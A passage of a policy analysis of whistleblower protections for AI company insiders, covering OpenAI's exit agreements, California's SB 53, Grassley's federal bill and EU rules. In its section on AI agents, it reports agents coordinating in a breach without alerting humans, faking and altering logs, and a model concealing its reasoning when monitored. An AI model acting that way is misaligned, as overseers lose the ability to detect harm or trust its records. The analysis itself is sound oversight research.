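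| Insiders report 10% of concealed problems, down from 50% | 8.2% | 31% | 7.5% |
| Companies conceal 20% of problems, down from 80% | 2.2% | 36% | 1.1% |
| Regulator starts at 1%, down from 10% | 0.8% | 17% | 0.4% |

The weight of an insider's report depends mostly on how much more likely insiders are to report a concealed problem than to raise a false alarm at a healthy company. In the original example, the rates are 50% and 2%, so a report is 25 times as likely when there is a concealed problem. If it were only five times as likely, the estimated chance of a concealed problem after a report would fall from 69% to 31%, whichever rate had changed. False alarms weaken the evidence this much because healthy companies far outnumber those with something to hide. How much can be inferred from silence depends much more on how often insiders report real problems than on how often they raise false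 alarms.

Someone who trusts company reports could fairly object to the 80% figure. If companies admit most of their problems, a clean report is already good evidence and insiders have less to add. The result also depends on the starting estimate. If that is 1%, most insider reports are false alarms, and the chance of a serious problem after one is 17%. That could still justify an inspection, but even a 69% chance would not justify a penalty.

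The 50% also combines the chance that some employee notices the problem with the chance that an employee who has noticed it speaks up. Legal protection mainly affects the second.

### Partial views and disagreement

Employees of a large AI company see their own team's work and some of what surrounds it. A tester may know that a model failed a test without knowing that another team has since fixed the fault. Similarly, in the dispute over OpenAI's code, staff could see how much the shared store revealed, but an engineer without access to the separate stores could not judge how well the company protected their contents.

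Better security will probably further limit what employees can see. OpenAI has restricted access to sensitive work, and AsiaOne reports that in August a senior executive moved a quarter of its production engineers to improving security infrastructure. There are good reasons for this. In October federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. He had also used an internal AI tool to look up executives' plans to visit Saudi Arabia, according to a court filing. But when a company keeps a project secret from most of its staff, as some OpenAI employees wanted, fewer people could notice that something is wrong with the project.

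People who see the same facts can judge them differently. In 2024, when a group of current and former OpenAI employees complained publicly that the company was putting growth first, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that most of the staff seemed content. This is weak evidence that the critics were wrong, since many employees worked on other things and some may have preferred not to complain. Still, an official who hears from one worried engineer should want to know whether ten colleagues saw the same results and weren't alarmed.

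Disagreement matters less when the report is about something an official can check. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and explained why in an essay in *The Atlantic* (summarised in Constantin 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He thought his former colleagues capable and well-meaning, but wrote that the company was not taking enough care as it rushed between launches. OpenAI responded that it was tightening security in its testing systems and working more with outside testers. Robinson's view deserves some weight because of the job he held, but an agency could not determine by inspection whether OpenAI was taking enough care. With the right records, it could determine whether the company had monitored a particular model during a particular test. Insiders are therefore most useful to government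 when they report specific events, with dates and the names of documents.

### When AI agents do the work

AI agents now do a growing share of the research at frontier developers, so fewer people may be present when something goes wrong. Suppose that each employee who sees a concealed problem has a 10% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With seven witnesses, the chance of at least one report is 52%, close to the figure calculated above. With two witnesses it is 19%, and hearing no report would then lower the regulator's estimate only to 6.8%. A law that made each witness more willing to report could offset some of this loss, but it would not help if nobody saw the problem.

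Casar wrote that roughly 1,200 agents coordinated with one another in the Hugging Face breach, that about 700 of them took part in the attack, and that "not one of them alerted a human". OpenAI's staff did not know about the break-in while it was happening, so none of them could have reported it. Months earlier, though, two employees had noticed that the company was not monitoring its models properly. As agents take over more of the work, insiders may be able to report less about particular incidents and more about gaps in the precautions around them, such as systems nobody monitors and alerts nobody reads.

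Automation can also create evidence, because agents' work leaves logs. One employee with access to those logs may be able to reconstruct what hundreds of agents did, which would be hard to do for hundreds of people. But this works only if the logs are accurate and someone can interpret them. Casar cited findings that the agents had faked some records and tried to alter others. Blumenthal noted that OpenAI had described its next model, GPT-6 Astra, as "less monitorable", and that the model showed signs of concealing its reasoning when it was aware of being monitored.

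Some researchers have proposed that AI systems should report wrongdoing themselves. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) sketch how this might work in *Whistleblowing and the machine*. A system that detected its developer breaking the rules would normally report first to the developer's compliance staff. If the developer did nothing, the report could go to an independent auditor and then to a regulator. In urgent cases, the system could skip the compliance staff. Someone would have to screen each report, and only designated investigators could see the system's identity.

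Slavkovik and colleagues acknowledge serious difficulties with AI systems that make disclosures. The systems might make false reports, and people might manipulate them into doing so. A reporting channel could give attackers a new way to extract secrets. Systems used at home or at work would have to respect their users' privacy, and the law does not settle who is liable when a machine wrongly discloses something. Companies would also have little reason to build such a system, since it would cost money and could expose them.

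Another weakness of using AI systems in place of human insiders is that the company under suspicion controls them. Slavkovik and colleagues note that a system's maker can monitor and modify its internal workings. A company that disliked what its system reported could retrain it, so officials who received no reports would not know whether there had been anything to report.

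## Why insiders stay silent, and whether protection changes that

The argument's third premise is that legal protection leads more employees to tell the government what they know. There is good evidence that fear keeps people at AI companies quiet, but the evidence that legal protection changes this is thinner and comes mostly from other industries.

### What deters an employee

Most American employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them at any time without giving a reason. A company that dismisses someone for a disclosure therefore doesn't have to say so. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that most OpenAI staff work on these terms and could lose large future payouts if dismissed.

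Those payouts are mostly shares, which usually vest (become the employee's property) in instalments over several years. Someone dismissed partway through loses the shares that haven't vested. A former employee can also have reason to stay quiet if the company can cancel her vested shares or exclude her from share sales it arranges.

Contracts can also keep insiders silent. A nondisclosure agreement forbids an employee to share confidential information, and a non-disparagement agreement forbids her to criticize the company, even based on public facts. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such agreements against whistleblowers. But the Institute for Law & AI points out that an employee cannot know beforehand what a court will decide, so even an unenforceable agreement can deter her. A company may write a very broad agreement out of ordinary caution, and few people turn down a job over the paperwork.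 In November 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind were still asking to be released from their agreements so they could discuss AI risks publicly, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*.

Many contracts also require disputes to go to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Arbitration is usually confidential, so colleagues seldom learn what happened or whether the employee won. Companies can also use it to silence people directly, as Meta did when it used an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former public policy director at Facebook, from promoting her book about the company. Transformer reported that at a London event in November 2025, she mimed sealing her lips whenever the conversation came near Facebook.

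Some of the risks of reporting are outside the employer's control. Only a few companies train frontier models, and an engineer known for reporting one of them may find the others reluctant to hire her, without having to give a reason. Foreign staff risk more, because someone on an H-1B work visa generally has 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country.

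Reputation also matters inside the company. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study in which AI workers did not raise their safety concerns in meetings because they feared for their reputations. A ban on dismissal would do little for someone who is afraid of looking foolish or difficult.

Finally, an employee may not know whether the law covers her. California's SB 53 gives its special protection to staff "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Gantt, a law student writing for the labour law blog OnLabor, observes that it is unclear who fits that description. A safety tester probably does, but an engineer who finds a security hole while working on something else may not. California's older whistleblower statute would protect her if the hole broke a law, but she would have to work out whether it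 did before reporting it, probably with a lawyer.

### The OpenAI exit agreements

OpenAI's exit agreement combined several of these deterrents. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of *Vox* reported that the company had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it. Piper wrote, in a passage quoted on Simon Willison's blog, that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the terms, could lose all their vested shares.

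Jacob Hilton, a researcher who had left on good terms about a year earlier, had signed. The Decoder's *OpenAI's oppressive gag orders silenced ex-employees until now* quotes him saying he did so "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity". Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher, refused to sign. Sayidali and colleagues put the amount he was risking at nearly $2 million, while Gantt puts it at about $1.7 million.

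OpenAI backed down within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his statement, in which he added that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that documents leaked to *Vox* soon afterwards showed that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing such terms, though a signature does not prove that he had read them. Whether he knew made little difference to departing staff, because the threat had been enough to make Hilton sign even though OpenAI never carried it out.

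On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested shares and would not, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its exit papers and released former staff from it, except where the clause bound both sides. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on an online forum, argued that the agreements had silenced hundreds of people and that few had publicly confirmed their release. The others' silence was hard to interpret, because some may have had nothing to say, while anyone still bound by the secrecy clause could not have disclosed that they were bound.

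On 4 June, thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

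1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will let staff raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, provided they protect trade secrets.
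4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter accepted that staff should first raise concerns through an adequate anonymous process, once one existed. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, one of the signatories, distinguishes trade secrets, which could help a competitor copy a system, from other confidential material such as internal discussions.

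The list of signatories is evidence of fear. All four who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, as did two former employees. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company who signed openly.

The exit agreements mainly restricted public criticism. A complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that summer bears more directly on the information gap because it concerned reports to the government. One or more anonymous whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's contracts broke securities rules. Their lawyers' press release, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), lists four alleged violations: the contracts made no exception for telling the SEC about securities violations, required the company's consent before an employee gave confidential information to federal authorities,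 kept the agreements themselves secret, and made staff give up the rewards Congress had created for whistleblowers. The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a nondisclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper one, and have it tell all past and present employees about their right to report.

OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators, according to Transformer. On 1 August, Senator Grassley (2024) asked Altman how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. A low number would not have been reassuring, because people with a complaint about their employer are unlikely to ask it for permission.

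### What has changed since 2024

Companies now have less power to silence staff. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) records that Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024. SB 53 now forbids frontier developers from using contracts or internal rules to prevent disclosures that the law protects.

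Two companies have also published policies on raising concerns. OpenAI published the first in October 2024, and Anthropic released a narrower one covering breaches of its own safety policy in December 2025. Four of the six major AI companies had still published none at that point, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders and campaigns for such policies. One AI company, which AIWI has not named, responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

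OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is much more permissive than the company's contracts allegedly were two years earlier. Staff may report to any outside authority, including Congress, without telling OpenAI in advance, and the company promises not to retaliate if they act in good faith. The policy links to the whistleblower page of California's attorney general. But its definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management", and a manager who wanted to punish someone might describe the punishment that way. The policy also treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including the press, as misconduct.

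AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judged OpenAI's expanded policy the most comprehensive at any frontier company, and found that it wholly or partly met eight of AIWI's thirteen earlier recommendations. AIWI's main worry was whether employees could enforce it. Company policies do not usually create legal rights, and employment contracts often say so explicitly. Insiders who know this may avoid using the internal channel, especially for complaints about senior managers.

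AIWI also warns that reporting inside a company may be riskier than it looks. It cites research finding that more than nine in ten people who brought federal retaliation cases against companies had first reported internally. That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if nine in ten whistleblowers report internally, they would make up nine in ten retaliation cases even if going to the government were just as risky. AIWI's stronger evidence is a Supreme Court ruling, *Digital Realty*, under which someone who reports only internally has no protection from the Dodd-Frank Act, the main law on reports to the SEC.

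A published policy does little if staff have not read it or do not believe it. *Call on AI companies* reports that many of the current and former insiders AIWI interviewed did not know, understand or trust their companies' reporting systems. Interviews by a campaign group cannot establish how common this is. AIWI has since designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University on what stops staff at six frontier companies from speaking up. Participants choose whether to respond and need not name their employer, so the survey should be better at identifying the barriers than at measuring how many people face them.

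### Whether protection brings more reports

The Institute for Law & AI expects a clear statute to help even employees whom existing law already covers. It argues that many people with useful information will say nothing by default, and that anything that makes reporting less uncertain or troublesome should bring some of them forward. A news story about a new law might be enough to do this. The argument is plausible, but the Institute offers no data.

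Research on workplace safety comes closer to testing whether protection leads insiders to speak up. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) studied increases in unemployment benefits in American states. Higher benefits soften the financial blow of losing a job, but they should not make a workplace more dangerous. When benefits rose, employees filed more safety complaints with the federal regulator. People evidently weigh the cost of retaliation, and some speak up when it falls.

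The finding supports the premise about how people behave, but it is little evidence of how large the effect would be at an AI company. Unemployment benefits replace a fair part of an ordinary worker's wage but almost none of what a senior AI researcher could lose. The study also measured the effect of a payment that arrives soon after dismissal, whereas whistleblower laws usually offer a legal claim, which may take years and may fail.

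There is no comparable measurement for AI companies. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised figures each year on the reports received from insiders under SB 53. Those figures will show how many people came forward, but there is no count from before the law took effect, so nobody will be able to tell how many did so because of it.

### Winning a claim and what it pays

How much a law reassures an employee depends on what she would recover and on her chance of winning. Senator Grassley's federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would provide reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees, and would override nondisclosure and arbitration agreements. SB 53 is weaker. *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), by two whistleblower lawyers, criticises it for not explicitly allowing compensation for lost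 income or emotional distress, unlike other California whistleblower laws.

None of these remedies fits the industry perfectly. Reinstatement returns an employee to managers who wanted her gone, perhaps after her project has ended. Double back pay may not cover her loss if most of it was in shares, unless the court counts the shares as pay or awards damages for them.

It is hard to prove that a company dismissed an employee because of her disclosure. The company can usually find a genuine fault in her record, and the people who know why it dismissed her still work there. The safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026 faces this difficulty. Lawmakers can shift some of the burden of proof to the employer, as California's general whistleblower statute does. The employee need only show that her disclosure contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing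 evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway.

Even a favourable standard of proof may not be enough to protect employees. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects people who report fraud at public companies, uses a similar one. In *Unfulfilled Expectations*, Richard Moberly (2007) examined more than 700 decisions from the law's first three years. Employees won only 3.6% of cases at the initial stage and 6.5% of appeals. He found that officials had read the law narrowly and rejected many cases by deciding that it did not cover the employee. SB 53 could have the same problem, because its definition of covered staff is uncertain.

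A lawmaker who wanted more disclosures would do better to make retaliation claims easier to win than to promise larger awards. Suppose an employee would lose $2 million if her company retaliated, and she puts the chance of that at 40%. Her expected loss from reporting is $800,000. If a law would repay her whole loss but she has only a 10% chance of winning, her expected loss is still $720,000. Doubling the award reduces it to $640,000. Keeping the original award but raising her chance of winning to 50% reduces it to $400,000. If the company is then half as likely to retaliate, it falls to $200,000. The calculation leaves out legal fees, delay and stress, which all make reporting less attractive but do not change the conclusion.

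### Cash rewards

A reward could cover losses that a court would not, such as a ruined career, and the employee would not have to prove retaliation to receive it. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) found signs that rewards encourage employees to expose fraud. Among 216 frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, employees revealed 41% of those in health care and only 14% of those in other industries. Health care companies often bill the government, and an employee who exposes fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Health care also differs from other industries in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. But 82% of the whistleblowing employees named in the study said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties changed, so most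 had losses to weigh against any reward.

One objection to rewards is that they attract false alarms. Reward programs usually limit this by paying only when a report leads to a penalty. Another objection is that employees will go straight to the government instead of telling a manager who could fix the fault the same day. An agency could discourage this by paying more to employees who reported the problem internally first.

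The larger problem for the information argument is that an insider who reports a grave danger that breaks no law would receive no reward, because there would be no penalty to share. Yet such reports are the most important for a new statute to encourage. The rewards may also be too small. SB 53 caps its civil penalty at $1 million per violation. Thirty per cent of that, the top rate the SEC pays, is $300,000, roughly a sixth of what Kokotajlo put at risk. A fund that replaced insiders' lost shares and paid their lawyers would suit the AI industry better, though someone would have to finance it and decide who deserved the money.

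### Would insiders speak anyway?

Many insiders have spoken out without much protection, including Kokotajlo and the signatories of the open letter. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned in February 2026 and warned the public about risks. By October, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that leading researchers were organising openly at their own companies. Sought-after researchers can often find another job quickly, so a law protecting them may do little to change whether they speak out.

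However, we can't tell from these cases how many others kept quiet, and the people who spoke were unusual. Many had already left, had savings, or hid their names. A contractor or a junior engineer on a visa has less to fall back on and may have seen more of the daily work. Public warnings also tend to be vague. Platformer noted in 2024 that the letter's signatories offered few details, perhaps because their agreements covered the details. An official who needs the date of a test and the name of a document gets little from a general warning. Protection could therefore improve what insiders report even if it did not greatly increase the number who speak.

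### False assurance

A weak law can hurt the people who rely on it. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An employee who has read only that California protects AI whistleblowers might put her name to a report she would otherwise have made anonymously, then learn that the law does not cover her.

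Supporters can reply that the risk of false assurance is a reason to write a better law and provide free legal advice. AIWI already urges insiders to see a lawyer before they report anything serious. False assurance may bring the government more information in the short run by encouraging people to speak. But that is an unattractive way to obtain it, and the gain would not last, because colleagues notice when someone loses her job after making a report. They may conclude that reporting is unsafe, even if the company had another reason for dismissing her.

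### If companies tell their staff less

A company that expects employees to report on it could give fewer of them access to sensitive work, discuss problems aloud instead of in writing, or keep test results within a small group. These steps would reduce what insiders know, which could cancel the law's benefit. Suppose, as before, that seven employees witness a concealed problem and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, so the chance of at least one report is 52%. If the law doubled each person's chance to 20%, the chance of at least one report would rise to 79%. But if the company responded by cutting the number of witnesses to three, it would fall to 49%, slightly lower than with no law.

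This would be hard to detect, because companies have other reasons to restrict information, such as the security concerns that OpenAI's own staff raised. A company would take many of the same steps to guard against spies as against whistleblowers.

Secrecy also harms the company, because researchers work faster when they can see one another's results, and a safety team that writes nothing down will repeat its mistakes. A company would probably accept that harm more readily to prevent a damaging newspaper story or the loss of a trade secret than to prevent a confidential report to an agency. It already faces the risk of leaks to the press regardless of whistleblower law, so a law that protected only reports to government might add little to its reasons for secrecy. Legislators could also require developers to keep records of safety tests and the decisions that followed. This would make it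 harder to avoid leaving evidence, though executives could still settle matters in unrecorded conversations.

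## Which dangers an employee should be protected for reporting

The argument's fourth premise is that the facts worth having include facts about dangers that involve no lawbreaking. If so, a statute that protects only reports of lawbreaking will not protect some of the reports that governments most need. American legislators have used three protection thresholds, which set the kind and degree of harm or wrongdoing a disclosure must concern before the law forbids retaliation.

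### Three thresholds

Most state whistleblower laws protect employees only when they report suspected lawbreaking. California's Labor Code section 1102.5, which covers employees in every industry, requires an employee to have reasonable cause to believe that her information discloses "a violation of state or federal statute" or a breach of a local, state or federal regulation (Counsel Stack, *California § 1102.5*, 2026). The section applies even when reporting is "part of the employee's job duties". Ganz and Koch (2026) warn in *AI Whistleblowing Law* that where a statute lacks this phrase, an employer can argue that a safety tester who reported a danger was only doing her job.

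A few laws protect employees who report a danger even when no law has been violated. The Institute for Law & AI notes that Illinois protects any employee with a good-faith belief that her employer's activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". The federal Whistleblower Protection Act uses almost the same words but covers only federal employees. New York has a similar rule for private employers. Senator Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would extend this kind of protection to AI workers nationally. It would cover reports of "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

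Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal courts have not read these words as requiring a catastrophe. But the word "specific" does exclude some warnings. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court considered the likelihood, timing and severity of the harm, and excluded speculative dangers. A researcher's warning about what models might do in ten years would probably fail that test.

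California's SB 53 added a catastrophe threshold for AI. Under the enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), an employee must have reasonable cause to believe that her company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, and that this danger results from a catastrophic risk. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will play a material part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

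- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Some risks do not count even if they are large enough, including risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form and risks from lawful federal government activity. A fall in share value does not count as property damage.

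The figures concern the size of the harm and not its probability, so a danger can fall below the threshold even if it would cause more deaths on average than one that qualifies. A danger with a 90% chance of killing 40 people would cause 36 deaths on average, but it falls below the threshold if it threatens nobody else. A danger with a 1% chance of killing 1,000 people would cause ten deaths on average, and it could qualify if a court considered a 1% chance "material". *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a 2026 analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, adds that a model could threaten hundreds of deaths at different times and places without threatening them in a "single incident".

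### Four cases

Suppose that an employee on the safety team of a large California developer reports each of the following to the state's attorney general.

Suppose an employee's tests show that a model gives strong help with biological weapons once a user bypasses its safeguards. The company releases it anyway, without breaking any rule. She has no lawbreaking to report, so section 1102.5 does not protect her. The danger threshold does protect her, and so does the catastrophe threshold, because biological weapons are on SB 53's list and could easily kill more than 50 people.

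If the model instead gives strong help with conventional explosives, she loses the protection of the catastrophe threshold too, however many people the bomb could kill. The Institute for Law & AI used this example to criticise an early draft of SB 53, and the enacted version has the same gap. Conventional explosives are not on the list of weapons, and a terrorist who follows a model's instructions is a human directing the act, so the other two routes do not apply either.

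In another case, the company misstates its test results. Before SB 53, this might have broken no law. Now a frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and a large one also may not make one about its compliance with its published safety framework. The company has a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Otherwise the employee is reporting a violation, and section 1102.5 protects her. But a false claim about the explosives tests would not concern catastrophic risk as the statute defines it, so it would be a violation only if it misrepresented the company's compliance with its framework or broke some other law.

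Finally, she notices that nobody is properly monitoring a new model during its tests, but no harm has occurred yet. Two OpenAI employees reportedly told executives about a similar problem months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. A large developer must comply with its own framework, so poor monitoring breaks the law if the framework promised better monitoring. The danger threshold would probably cover her if she could name the model, the test and the likely harm, but a report that only said "we should monitor more" might be too general. It is doubtful whether the catastrophe threshold would cover her. An escape from the test environment is the right kind of event, but she would need good grounds to foresee more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, and she has seen only poor monitoring.

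| What the employee reports | Lawbreaking threshold | Danger threshold | Catastrophe threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong help with biological weapons, no rule broken | No | Yes | Yes |
| Strong help with conventional explosives, no rule broken | No | Yes | No |
| Misstated test results | Yes, if a ban such as SB 53's applies | Only if the misstatement hides such a danger | Only if it hides a catastrophic risk |
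| Careless monitoring before any harm | Only if the company's framework or another law required better | Probably, if the report is specific | Doubtful |

The cases support the fourth premise, since an official would want to hear about both weapons results even though neither involves lawbreaking. They also suggest that the lawbreaking and danger thresholds work best together. A company can misstate results without concealing any particular danger, and officials would still want to know that its reports are unreliable. Adding the catastrophe threshold would cover no further cases, because SB 53 requires a specific and substantial danger as well as a catastrophic risk.

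How many serious dangers are lawful depends on what the law requires, and that is changing. LawAI considers SB 53's main achievement for whistleblowers to be that all employees can now report breaches of the new transparency rules. They can report an incident that the company should have disclosed, or a departure from its framework. But each company writes its own framework, so a developer that promised weekly monitoring would break the law by skipping a week, while one that promised only "appropriate" monitoring might not. Staff at the company that promised less would then have less legal protection for reporting the same neglect.

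### Who qualifies under SB 53

Every employee may report a violation, but only the safety staff whom SB 53 calls "covered employees" are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that involves no violation of the law.

Courts have not yet settled who belongs to that group. LawAI thinks most staff whose work relates to safety probably do. Security engineers may belong too, because one kind of critical safety incident is unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes loss of property. On a strict reading, the group might include only the few people assigned to work on catastrophic risks.

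The employer must also qualify, by having trained or started training a model above the law's computing threshold. In January 2026, LawAI identified only two companies publicly known to have done so, OpenAI and xAI. Once an employer qualifies, its staff may report dangers from any of its general-purpose models, including smaller ones.

Earlier versions of the bill protected many more people. One California Legislature analysis describes protection for employees and contractors, and a later one refers to any "employee" who reports a "critical risk". Winshell, in the San Francisco Public Press, traces the narrowing to amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, days before the final votes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the removal of contractors among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". Removing contractors was a significant loss,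 because AI companies often hire them to test models by attacking them. A contractor who works full-time for one company might persuade a court that she is an employee, but she could not be sure of succeeding.

Some changes broadened the law. The early draft that the Institute for Law & AI criticised required a risk to more than 100 people, and the enacted law lowered that figure to 50. The draft also covered only false or misleading statements, while the enacted law covers any violation of its transparency rules. SB 53 also forbids contracts that stop employees from reporting, at least for covered employees, whereas the general statute forbids only a "rule, regulation, or policy" that does so. Without this addition, individual nondisclosure agreements might have been a loophole.

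Under SB 53, a covered employee may report a catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require actual harm, but the list of incidents determines which employees are covered, not what they may report. Winshell writes that the law protects employees only after harm has happened, unless they predict a catastrophe, which makes it sound narrower than it is.

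SB 53 also requires large developers to run an internal channel through which covered employees can report dangers anonymously. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates, and must share reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter, except any whom the report accuses. An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but to sue for retaliation she needs reasonable cause for that belief, which is a stricter standard. LawAI points out that an employee could use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and then have no claim under SB 53 when the company punishes her. The law does not expressly forbid companies to try to identify the person who made a report. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliating, although the employee can also sue for damages.

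### The federal proposals

Grassley's bill would protect far more people than SB 53. The U.S. Senate text covers current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business, whatever its computing power or revenue. They could report dangers, any violation of federal law connected with AI, and any security lapse that could let somebody steal a state-of-the-art system. An engineer who found that hundreds of colleagues could copy a leading model's weights could report it without estimating how many people might die as a result.

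This breadth makes it harder for a government to learn about frontier models. A bank clerk who reports a lending algorithm for breaking federal discrimination law would have the same protection as a tester at OpenAI. Her report may well deserve protection, but officials would receive it alongside the reports about biological weapons, and someone would have to separate them.

The bill's wording could exclude useful reports in two ways. The only legal violations it covers are federal, so someone who reported a breach of SB 53 would also need to show a federal violation or a danger, or else rely on California's statute. The bill also protects reports of a *failure to respond* to a danger. If a tester found an alarming result on Monday and told an agency on Tuesday, her employer could argue that it had not yet had time to respond. She would still be protected if she reasonably believed that the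 company was ignoring the problem, but a bill meant to bring in early warnings would work better if it covered the danger itself.

Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, and it went to the Senate's labour committee. It was still there in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Coons tried to get nearly identical protections passed faster by filing them as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment added contractors, but the original bill already covered independent contractors.

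The amendment's prospects were poor by early December. Senators had filed many amendments to the defence bill, and on 23 June the Senate ordered a batch of them to "lie on the table", which left them available for a later vote without adopting them (Congressional Record, 2026). On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated between the two chambers. Negotiators had worked from the version the House passed on 22 July and the version the committee approved on 16 June, which predates the whistleblower amendment. They could have added the whistleblower protections, but the committee's announcement does not mention them.

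The Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft, also includes whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues approve "to an extent" of its main features, including a reasonable-belief standard and a ban on agreements that force disputes into arbitration, but they consider Grassley's bill stronger. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a separate July bill, drawn from parts of the draft, that would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers.

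Congress has been slow to pass AI safety bills in general. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two of them that month. For now, an employee in California who discovers a danger that breaks no law must rely on SB 53 for protection.

### The European rules

The European Union protects a broad range of reports, even though it ties protection to breaches of law. Its 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas, and it defines a breach to include conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules, even if the conduct is not strictly unlawful. Article 87 of the AI Act adds infringements of that Act to the list, and it applies from 2 August 2026 under the timetable the EU adopted in 2024.

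The AI Act also makes more dangers unlawful than American law does. Developers of the riskiest general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include serious threats to public health and safety. In the first of the four cases, releasing the model without adequate safeguards could be an infringement. An employee in Europe might therefore be able to report that danger as a breach, without having to meet a separate danger threshold.

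The directive covers contractors, shareholders, trainees, job applicants and former staff, as well as colleagues and relatives whom the employer might punish in the employee's place. LawAI regrets that SB 53 doesn't protect relatives in a similar way, since in the San Francisco area both spouses often work in AI. But the directive operates through the national laws of EU members, so it would probably do little to help an engineer who worked and lost her job in San Francisco.

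| | Labor Code 1102.5 | SB 53's danger clause | Grassley's bill | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees in any industry | Safety staff at frontier developers | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Workers, contractors, shareholders, applicants and others |
| Recipients | Government agencies, managers, colleagues able to investigate | California's attorney general, a "federal authority", managers, other safety staff able to investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, colleagues able to act | The company, national and EU authorities, and the public in limited circumstances |
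| Belief required | Reasonable cause | Reasonable cause | Reasonable belief | Reasonable grounds to think the information true |
| Attempts to silence staff | Forbids rules and policies | Forbids rules, policies and contracts | No contract can waive the rights | No contract can waive the rights |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | In force | No recorded progress beyond committee | AI Act infringements included from August 2026 |

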